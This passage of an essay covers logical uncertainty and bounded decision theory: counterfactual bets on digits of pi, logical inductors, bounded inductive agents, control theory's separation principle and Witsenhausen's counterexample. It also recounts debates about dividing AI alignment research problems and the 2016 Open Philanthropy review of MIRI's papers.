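Then the agent learns that the digit is odd, and the predictor asks for the 100 dollars. Paying now would only lose the agent that money. The earlier agent would have wanted to force its later self to pay, but the later self wants to refuse, although neither has made a mistake about the digit.

Benson-Tilsen describes this as a change in what the agent cares about. Before the calculation, the agent gave up money in worlds with an odd digit for the sake of worlds with an even one. Afterwards, it gives the even worlds no weight. An agent that had known the digit all along but stopped valuing the even worlds would change its choices in the same way. As in Jeffrey's theory, only the product of weight and value affects the decision, so a change in either can have the same effect.

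The same conflict arises with an ordinary coin, and the remedy is well known. An updateless agent chooses its whole policy using its initial beliefs, so it pays when the coin lands the wrong way. With a digit of pi, it is unclear which initial beliefs to use. They must leave the digit uncertain but include enough mathematics for the agent to work out what each policy leads to. Benson-Tilsen's "thin" prior would meet both requirements. Computing it more precisely would add no new logical facts to it, but an agent could use it to learn from the results of later computations.

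A logical inductor does not provide such a prior. Benson-Tilsen considers asking one for the probability of a value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, given only some basic axioms of arithmetic. On day 10 it will at best assign about 50 per cent. By day 10¹⁰⁰ the probability will be close to 0 or 1, even though it is still conditional only on the axioms, because the traders have had time to compute the digit and their bets have moved the price. Stopping the inductor early leaves the digit uncertain, but its prices for most other statements may then be poor. This is why the proposer in the discussion about money pumps wanted a theory without a setting for how long to run the inductor.

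Some logical facts can safely go into the prior. If the predictor used the fifth decimal digit of pi, which is a 9, most people would see no reason to pay. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, since the instability comes only from facts that the agent learns later. One could draw the line by giving the agent, when it forms its early beliefs, thinking time proportional to the length of each question. "The trillionth digit of pi" is a short phrase, so the agent would not have time to compute the digit and would pay. If the question were instead about the trillionth digit of a sequence that alternates between odd and even, the agent would see the answer almost at once and would not pay.

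Readers of Benson-Tilsen's post disagreed about what the problem shows. One thought the traders' hidden learning was a problem for beliefs alone. Some traders might predict badly to influence whoever relies on the prices, so nobody could fully trust an inductor at any finite time. Another response was that maximising expected utility might itself be wrong. Benson-Tilsen suggested that a good thin prior might depend partly on human judgement, in which case mathematics alone could not determine it.

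The example shows that an agent can use a credence both to forecast the digit and to weigh the possible worlds when choosing a policy. After the calculation, the right forecast is "odd". A theory of logical uncertainty can provide forecasts without mentioning goals, but if the agent should go on giving weight to a world it knows to be impossible, accuracy can't be the reason. Someone who thinks the agent should refuse to pay needs only the forecast, but has to accept that their agent would pay a good deal beforehand to be unable to refuse.

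Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove in *Understanding Trust* that an updateless agent which chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify its later self, provided that its success depends only on its outward behaviour. Such an agent gains nothing by forcing a later choice, because it could instead adopt a policy that includes that choice. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could work out its entire policy in one calculation. The theorem also takes the initial beliefs as given, so a bounded agent applying it to the bet with the predictor would still need something like a thin prior.

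In Dai's original version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but creates a new problem. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button on two occasions, with no memory of the other occasion. It gets ten dollars for pressing green both times, five for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that it presses red on the other occasion with probability *r*, pressing green is worth 10(1 − *r*) and pressing red is worth 5*r*. It therefore presses red whenever *r* is above ⅔, even though pressing green both times would pay more. To prove that such an agent won't want to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never falls into traps like this, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

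The buttons may be a more serious problem than the predictor for separating beliefs from goals. An agent that is sure it presses red will press red both times, and the same holds for green. Each belief turns out to be correct, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one. The only reason to prefer the belief in green is that the agent wants ten dollars more than five. This can happen because statements about the agent's own program, unlike statements about the digits of pi, can depend on what the agent believes about them.

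### Learning to choose without credences in statements

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) model bounded choice on logical induction, but without assigning credences to mathematical statements. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. In each round it picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory never refers to the rewards the other options would have given, so the agent does not have to suppose that it does something it won't do.

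They show why this matters with a choice between two options. One always pays ½. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure ½ in this same situation, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice. If it knew it would take the ½, the other option would be worth 1, so it would switch. If it knew it would take the other option, that option would be worth 0, so it would take the ½ instead. Therefore, no agent can consistently follow standard decision theory in this problem.

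In their theory, the agent consults a set of *hypotheses*, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. The agent also states its own estimate of the reward it will get. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two requirements:

1. It does not overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. It has good grounds for ignoring a hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The total of the rewards minus the promises in those tests must fall without limit.

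Suppose that in round *t* the agent can take either a sure sum *x* or a ticket that pays the 2*ᵗ*th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure sum and promises exactly *x*. The payoff always matches the promise, so the agent has no grounds for ignoring this hypothesis, and its estimate must eventually be at least *x* in every round. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.45. If the agent can detect no pattern in the digits, a thousand tests will pay about 500 in total, which is more than the 450 promised. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to at least 0.45, and hypotheses that promise 0.49 or 0.499 push it towards ½.

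The agent now has to estimate at least ½ or *x*, whichever is larger, and the rule against overestimating means it must earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the ticket when *x* is below ½ and the sure sum when *x* is above ½, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It therefore behaves as if its credence that each digit is 1 were ½. But the ½ is an estimate of its own reward, and the agent need not have any opinion about pi.

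Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for *pseudorandom lotteries* in general. If no efficient method can pick out rounds in which an option pays more or less than its stated average, the agent earns at least that average in the long run. They prove a similar result for options with a guaranteed minimum, so a Dutch book can't make the agent lose money in the long run. When the agent can choose between a sure ½ and the option that pays 1 only if the agent doesn't take it, it learns to take the ½ almost every time, because a hypothesis that recommends the ½ and promises ½ never fails.

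The promises prevent a mistake that agents could make if they just repeated whatever had earned high rewards. Suppose that in each round the agent chooses from a list of numbers and receives the number it picks. Always picking the largest is best. But if the agent happens to test this policy mainly on lists of small numbers, and a worse policy on lists of large ones, the worse policy will have the higher average. Judging each hypothesis against its own promises avoids comparing these averages. Random testing would also prevent the mistake, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on whether the agent has a random device that its environment can't predict.

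They build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, so the algorithm pays every hypothesis a small allowance to give it further chances. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, but the total paid per round shrinks towards zero, so overestimates caused by the allowance become negligible.

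The agent's running time for each decision must grow faster than that of the hypotheses it considers, but only slightly. If it only matched theirs, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it could never test the promise.

Learning may still be very slow. One allowance that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest gives the *i*th hypothesis 1/(*n* · *i*²) in round *n*. The tenth hypothesis would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ rounds to accumulate 0.45 from its allowance alone. Replacing *n* with its square root would cut this to about 500 rounds and still meet their conditions, but the results concern only the long run under either formula. They say that their agent need not bet sensibly on pi at the start. In their view, no theory could specify how best to use ten hours of computing on any given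 problem, or at what odds to bet on a particular conjecture.

### When two such agents meet

The theory gives weaker guidance when two of these agents play a game against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, game theorists' name for a result showing that many outcomes are possible. For any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed choice, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will come as close as one likes to that pattern. Conversely, each player always gets at least what it could guarantee itself, as long as its hypotheses include the simplest ones.

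In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, each player can guarantee itself 1. The agents can therefore learn to cooperate almost all the time. Fear of later punishment, the usual explanation for cooperation, does not apply here because each agent cares only about the reward in the current round. Standard regret-minimising methods lead to mutual defection.

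The proof relies on conveniently timed tests. Suppose both agents estimate a reward of 1.5 and nearly always cooperate. The agent must test a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3, but it does so only in the rare rounds when the other player defects. The hypothesis then earns 1 and loses credibility, although it would have earned 3 in an ordinary round. The requirement to test hypotheses therefore doesn't ensure that the tests are representative, and the theory permits mutual defection as well as cooperation.

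Oesterheld and colleagues have a good reason not to use regret as their standard. In one of their examples, an agent chooses option 1 with probability *p*, and a predictor sets the rewards accordingly. Option 1 pays ¼ + *p*/2, and option 2 pays *p*/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns ¾ but has a regret of ¼, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret, because both options then pay ¼. Minimising regret therefore means giving up half a unit of reward.

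The theory also doesn't solve the problem of the predictor and the digit of pi. If the agent faced a new digit each time, and always learned the digit before having to pay, it would learn to refuse, because a hypothesis that recommends refusing and predicts no loss would always be right. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately restrict the theory to rewards in the current round, so they don't claim to have found a policy the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

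This is still the best evidence that an agent can learn to bet well on mathematics without a theory of credences in mathematical statements. However, the agent needs more help from its environment than a logical inductor does. It observes its reward after each round, so someone must compute the digit whenever it takes the ticket, and by round 100 that is roughly digit 10³⁰. A logical inductor can set a price for a bet on such a digit long before anyone computes it.

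Beliefs kept separate from goals are also easier to reuse. An agent with a credence of one half in "the digit is odd" can immediately value a ticket on "even", or a ticket whose prize is something other than dollars. A boundedly rational inductive agent has learned only the rewards of its own choices, and needs either new tests or hypotheses that already connect one kind of ticket with another. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion would make an agent respect logical relations as logical inductors do. They also conjecture that one could build their agents out of logical inductors by adding some randomness to the choices. If that conjecture is right, a theory of credences that does not mention goals would be one way, though not the only way, to get a theory of choice.

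## What dividing a problem gains and risks

Researchers who want to build a good bounded agent can start with credences or with choice, and work on either can lead to the other. The 2011 commenter warned against mistaking one problem for three, but researchers can also make the opposite mistake of merging several problems into one and assuming this deals with them.

### When a reduction counts as a solution

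A dispute about this arose in 2014 over *naturalised induction*, the problem of giving an agent sensible starting beliefs about a world that contains the agent itself. Hutter's AIXI has no such beliefs. It predicts an endless stream of observations, and none of its hypotheses allow for its own destruction, so it might drop an anvil on its hardware to see what happens. A series of LessWrong posts, including Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), set out the difficulty.

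One reader thought that updateless decision theory had already solved it. Mathematical facts have consequences for physical objects. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. An agent's decision is also a mathematical fact, about the output of its program, so the agent can ask what would follow in each possible universe if its program gave a certain output. To do this it must know which physical systems run its program, but it needs the same sort of knowledge to predict what any computer will do. The reader argued that researchers solve a problem when they reduce it to another they have to solve anyway, unless the reduction is wrong or the other problem turns out to be avoidable.

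A critic disagreed that this "solved" the problem, replying that at best the reader had reduced one aspect of one aspect of a large problem to something updateless decision theory itself left open, since nobody knew how to write Dai's "mathematical intuition" subroutine. The reader also hoped that a principled approach to logical uncertainty would explain how an agent can reason about the same world at several levels, from physical laws up to everyday objects. The critic compared this to expecting probability theory to supply the one correct prior. A principled theory of logical uncertainty would probably look like the core of probability theory. It would require too much computation to use directly, so somebody would still have to add a bounded version, and then some further invention comparable to causal models.

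The series' author added that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or gives some insight into the original ones. One can turn every problem about safe AI into a single problem by calling each a component of the agent's utility function or policy, without getting any closer to an answer. The author also pointed out that a badly designed superintelligence would solve naturalised induction for itself. That wouldn't help people trying to design a safe one, because its method might not work in a system they could understand.

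In the bet on pi, a designer can merge the two problems by replacing "what credence should the agent have?" with "which program earns the most?" This makes the work easier if the designer can test programs on digits already computed. It doesn't help with statements whose truth is unknown, because the designer has no scores to compare.

Later work supports the critic. Two years after the exchange, Garrabrant and colleagues produced a principled theory of logical uncertainty in *Logical Induction*, but their algorithm was far too slow to use. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed reasoning at several levels as a separate open problem.

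### When estimating and acting come apart

In one well-known case, control theorists can prove that dividing a problem costs nothing. Suppose an autopilot has to bring a ship back on course. The ship is off course by some distance *x*. The autopilot can't observe *x* directly, but its instruments give it an estimate with mean *m* and variance *s*². It chooses a correction *u*, and pays (*x* + *u*)² for the error that remains and *ru*² for the effort. The expected cost is

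E[(*x* + *u*)² + *ru*²] = (*m* + *u*)² + *s*² + *ru*²,

which is smallest when *u* = −*m*/(1 + *r*). The uncertainty adds *s*² to the cost whatever the autopilot does. The engineer who designs the steering can therefore treat *m* as if it were the true distance, and the engineer who designs the estimator doesn't need to know *r*.

The *separation principle* extends this result to a long series of corrections, under these conditions:

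- The system is linear, with known coefficients. Each new state is a fixed multiple of the last one, plus a fixed multiple of the correction, plus noise, and the measurements depend on the state in a similar way.
- The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve.
- The costs are quadratic, as in the formula above.
- A single controller makes all the decisions and remembers all its measurements and corrections.

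The best controller then has two parts that engineers can design separately: a Kalman filter, which is a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, and a rule that multiplies the filter's estimate by numbers fixed in advance. This works because the controller can subtract the known effects of its own corrections, so no correction makes later measurements more or less informative.

A weaker form of separation holds more widely. An agent with perfect memory and unlimited computation can always work out the probability of each possible state before considering its goals. But it may need the whole distribution to choose well, whereas the autopilot needs only the mean.

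An agent with a minute to bet on pi fails to meet several of the conditions. Its gains and losses aren't quadratic, but this matters little because it can use a credence where the autopilot uses a mean. A more serious problem is that its estimates take time to compute. Running the program is an action that changes what the agent will know, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the stakes. The agent may also lack the memory to keep everything it has worked out.

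Limited memory alone is enough to destroy the separation. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published an example with linear equations, Gaussian noise and quadratic penalties, but with two controllers, a mover and a guesser, who don't share what they know. A number *x* is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The mover sees *x* exactly and can shift it by any amount *u*, for a penalty of 0.04*u*². The guesser then sees the shifted number plus noise with standard deviation 1, guesses the shifted number, and incurs a penalty equal to the square of the error. If the guesser could also see what the mover saw, the mover would do nothing, the guesser would name *x*, and the total penalty would be zero.

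Without that information, the best linear strategies have an average cost of 0.96. Witsenhausen showed that a nonlinear strategy does much better. The mover shifts every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, which gives an average cost of about 0.40. The guesser can then tell 5 from −5 almost every time, so its errors add almost nothing to the cost. Other researchers have since found strategies with an average cost of about 0.17.

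The mover's shift is both an action and a message. If the guesser sees a 3, its best guess is 5 when the mover uses Witsenhausen's strategy, but about 2.9 when the mover does nothing. The mover's best strategy depends on how heavily shifts are penalised. An engineer therefore can't design how the guesser estimates without knowing the penalty, even though the guesser never incurs it.

An agent with little memory has the same relation to its earlier self. Suppose some early thinking will leave it with a credence of 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6 that a digit of pi is even, and it can store only a yes or a no. If it expects a bet that wins ten dollars on "even" and loses eight on "odd", it should record whether its credence is above 8/18, or about 0.44, so both 0.45 and 0.6 are stored as a yes. If the bet will instead win eight and lose ten, the threshold is 10/18, or about 0.56, and 0.45 should be stored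 as a no, so no single rule for recording a yes or a no is best for both bets. An agent that can store the credence itself doesn't need to know in advance which bet it will face.

### Solving no more than the problem requires

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards a specific one. His main example was classification, where sorting points into two groups requires only the boundary between them. One could derive the boundary by estimating how each group is distributed and working out which group is more likely at every point, but limited data may be enough to find the boundary without being enough to estimate the distributions. Support vector machines, which Vapnik helped to develop, find the boundary directly.

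The bet that wins ten dollars or loses eight has a boundary of this kind, since the agent only has to know whether its credence is above 8/18. Suppose it estimates the share of even digits by counting digits already computed, and the true share is one half. After *n* digits, two standard errors are about 1/√*n*. The threshold is 1/18 below one half, so about 18² = 324 digits are enough to show that the agent should bet. It doesn't need to estimate the share to within 0.01, which would take about 10,000 digits.

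When the threshold is closer to one half, the agent has to do more work, but the decision matters less. If the agent stood to lose $9.90 instead of $8, it would need to count about 158,000 digits to be as sure that it should bet, and the bet would be worth only five cents on average.

The comparison changes if the agent will face many bets. Suppose it counts fresh digits for each bet and keeps only the yes or no. After 31 bets with thresholds about as far from one half as 8/18, it has counted as many digits as it would need for an estimate accurate to within 0.01. With that estimate, it could also have answered most bets at odds not yet offered. Weather forecasters publish a probability of rain for much the same reason, since pedestrians, farmers and roofers can all use it to make different decisions.

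Vapnik's advice is strongest when the problem is fixed and data or time is limited. It counts against running a logical inductor to decide on a single bet, because the inductor assigns probabilities to statements from all of mathematics. The advice has less force for an agent whose designers don't know what decisions it will face.

Designers may also want to keep beliefs separate from decisions because beliefs are easier to vet. In a discussion of research strategy that MIRI (2014) published, Dario Amodei asked Yudkowsky whether a larger AI could safely include a visual system trained by a company such as Google. Yudkowsky was broadly happy with a well-understood learning algorithm that formed perceptions and made no policy decisions. He was more nervous about a method that mutates policies, tries them in simulation and keeps whichever has worked best, because it no longer separates believing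 from acting. Success in ten thousand simulations is weak evidence about how a policy will perform in the real world if the real world differs from the simulations.

Yudkowsky's safest case was a component whose output is something like a proof. The rest of the system can use a proof wherever it came from, provided that whatever produced it can't break out and do damage. Jacob Steinhardt objected that this was an extreme case, and that a system could also use a black box's output without simply accepting it. Credences in unproved statements fall under Steinhardt's description. Nobody can check a credence of one half about a far digit the way they can check a proof. Designers would have to judge the method that produced it by its record on other digits, so Yudkowsky's worry about changed circumstances applies to beliefs too.

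### Parts that interact weakly

In 1962 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described when one can study the parts of a system separately. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. Each part then behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others only through their aggregate behaviour.

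Simon's example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls but are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room soon reaches a nearly even temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. Someone studying the building can therefore study each room separately for the first few hours, then treat each room as having a single temperature over the following days.

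An agent's beliefs about pi and its goals nearly meet this condition. During the minute before a bet closes, changing the prize does not change the evidence about the digit. Over a longer period, the agent's goals affect its beliefs by determining how long it spends on each question. A theory of credences can treat that time as given, much as Simon treats the temperature of a neighbouring room.

Beliefs about the agent's own actions don't meet the condition. In the problem with the red and green buttons, the agent presses whichever one it expects to press. Its beliefs and choices determine each other immediately, so neither changes slowly enough to be treated as fixed while the other is worked out. The case for a separate theory of logical uncertainty is therefore stronger for digits of pi than for the statements about its own program that an agent uses to compare actions.

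Demski and Garrabrant divide their subject even though they don't think that its parts come apart. They study agents that are part of the world they act on, and sort the open problems under four headings:

- decision theory, which asks how an agent can choose when its choice is one more fact about the world;
- embedded world-models, which concerns models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world;
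- robust delegation, which concerns building a more capable successor that still serves the original goals;
- subsystem alignment, which is about keeping an agent's parts from working against each other.

"Embedded Agency" describes the difficulties behind its four headings as overlapping. For example, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which blurs the line between the agent's actions and everything else. The paper treats the four headings as subproblems of one concept.

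Logical uncertainty is hard to assign to a single subproblem. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda gave it its own heading, next to decision theory. Demski and Garrabrant later put it under world-models, but they also list combining it with Dai's updateless approach as a problem in decision theory. A researcher could solve the world-models part and still not know how the agent should choose, which is roughly what happened with logical induction.

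Dividing a problem can still help when its parts interact strongly. In April 2016, MIRI's post *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* announced inductive coherence, which respects logical relations, and EvOp, which matches frequencies. MIRI was most excited about having separated two standards of good reasoning and stated each exactly, which left the question of whether one algorithm could meet both. Garrabrant and colleagues published such an algorithm that September. Running one partial solution after the other would not have combined them, but having both made clear what a joint solution had to do.

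Simon also described a more ordinary gain from dividing work. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches with a thousand parts, and phone calls from customers keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts and loses only the one in hand. Simon estimated that if there were a one in a hundred chance of a call each time they added a part, Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Research is also interrupted, and a finished theorem about half of a problem is not lost when that happens.

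### The 2016 dispute over research priorities

Which part to study became a funding decision in 2016, when the Open Philanthropy Project considered a grant to MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI submitted five recent results, four of them on logical uncertainty. The reviewers were eight outsiders (seven computer science professors and one graduate student) and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the reviews of three papers, including the two that MIRI had announced in April.

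One outside reviewer worked on making good decisions under computational limits, in the tradition of Horvitz and Russell. The reviewer found it very interesting to model decision-makers with limited resources and to help them compute probabilities, but thought the paper on inductive coherence did little for either purpose. Its algorithm takes doubly exponential time, so a decision-maker with little time would have to use an early estimate, with no assurance that it was close to the limit the estimates approach. The reviewer strongly suspected that no program could decide whether an estimate was within a given distance of that limit.

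As suspected, no program can always tell whether the current credence in a statement is within 0.1 of its final value. Suppose such a program existed. Then for any statement, one could keep improving the credence until the program answered yes. The final value is 1 for a provable statement and 0 for a refutable one, so the credence would be at least 0.9 if the statement were provable and at most 0.1 if it were refutable. This would give a general method for separating provable statements from refutable ones, which is impossible. The same argument applies to the prices of a logical inductor.

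Another outsider, reviewing the paper on delayed answers, criticised its use of infinitely many experts and unlimited computing power, and found it "intriguing if not self-defeating" to answer a question about scarce computing this way. Soares defended slow algorithms by arguing that the older ideals can't be computed at all.

An adviser made the same complaint about a system that thinks for a fixed time and then acts. Inductive coherence allows such a system to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computing would correct the mistake. A system that misses some patterns could still be perfectly safe if its credences were well calibrated. Soares agreed that pursuing perfection can get in the way of a good solution, but said the research was meant to fill basic gaps in our understanding of reasoning, not to achieve perfection.

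The adviser also expected stronger results to come easily from studying a real system, which is the by-product view applied to research. AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it can win from one position, its estimates should also show that it can win from any position where it can move to that one. The adviser expected AlphaGo to satisfy such conditions given a large enough search. That is right for Go, where a complete search would settle every position, but arithmetic contains statements that no search for proofs can settle.

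An outside reviewer of a paper on proof-checking systems that reason about themselves called its results an important milestone, but the two advisers who reviewed it doubted that practical AI systems would face the problem it addressed. One adviser expected future systems to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it was useful. Soares answered that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates something that wouldn't work, though he didn't expect practical systems to be theorem provers. MIRI studied credences in logical sentences because logic already had well-developed tools for stating claims about programs, which made it the simplest setting for studying limited reasoning.

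This defence works only if the simple setting resembles real systems. It would fail if good heuristics don't approximate any single ideal, just as a person catching a ball doesn't approximate a calculation of its path.

Some reviewers were sympathetic to the topic. One adviser thought that any good formal theory of bounded rationality would probably need an account of logical uncertainty, and described a reduction that might make such an account useful. A designer who doesn't know the right model of the world can use a very large family of models, such as all programs up to some length. This replaces the risk of having the wrong model with the risk of computing the family's predictions incorrectly. It is progress if errors of computation are easier to manage than errors in the model, which is the test the series' author applied in 2014. The adviser was not convinced, because even a huge family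 can be subtly wrong, and preferred to design systems that could tolerate such mistakes.

Soares thought the two April papers were not especially compelling separately, but were interesting because of how they related to each other. He had told Open Philanthropy before the reviews that he counted them as one result. He had also predicted a lukewarm response, giving a 20 per cent chance that an outside reviewer would rate the paper on inductive coherence as good, and an 8 per cent chance for the paper on delays. The papers went to different outside reviewers, who had little reason to consider the connection. But the adviser who discussed AlphaGo noticed it, and thought the difficulty of reconciling the two standards might lead to something useful.

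Soares thought his deeper disagreement with the advisers was about two other matters. He believed they underestimated how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and how easily basic research could change which kind of AI came first. In comments that Soares attached, Yudkowsky described a more modest benefit. He expected simple ideas to matter more than difficult proofs, and thought the main gain came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved.

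Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI 1.5 million dollars a year for two years, but gave 500,000. Its advisers agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. The following year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced 3.75 million dollars over three years. Open Philanthropy increased its support mainly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of logical induction, but most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical.

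Logical induction supports Soares's judgement that the April papers belonged together. One reviewer had asked for natural examples where MIRI's method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not, and the new algorithm provided several, including distant digits of pi. But it didn't resolve the complaint about decision-makers with little time, because its guarantees still concern the long run.

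The advisers were also right to plan for deep learning, which has produced the most capable AI systems since then. Theoretical work like MIRI's did not change which kind of AI came first. But the success of deep learning systems at reasoning doesn't show whether they can be made safe without a principled account of how they reason.
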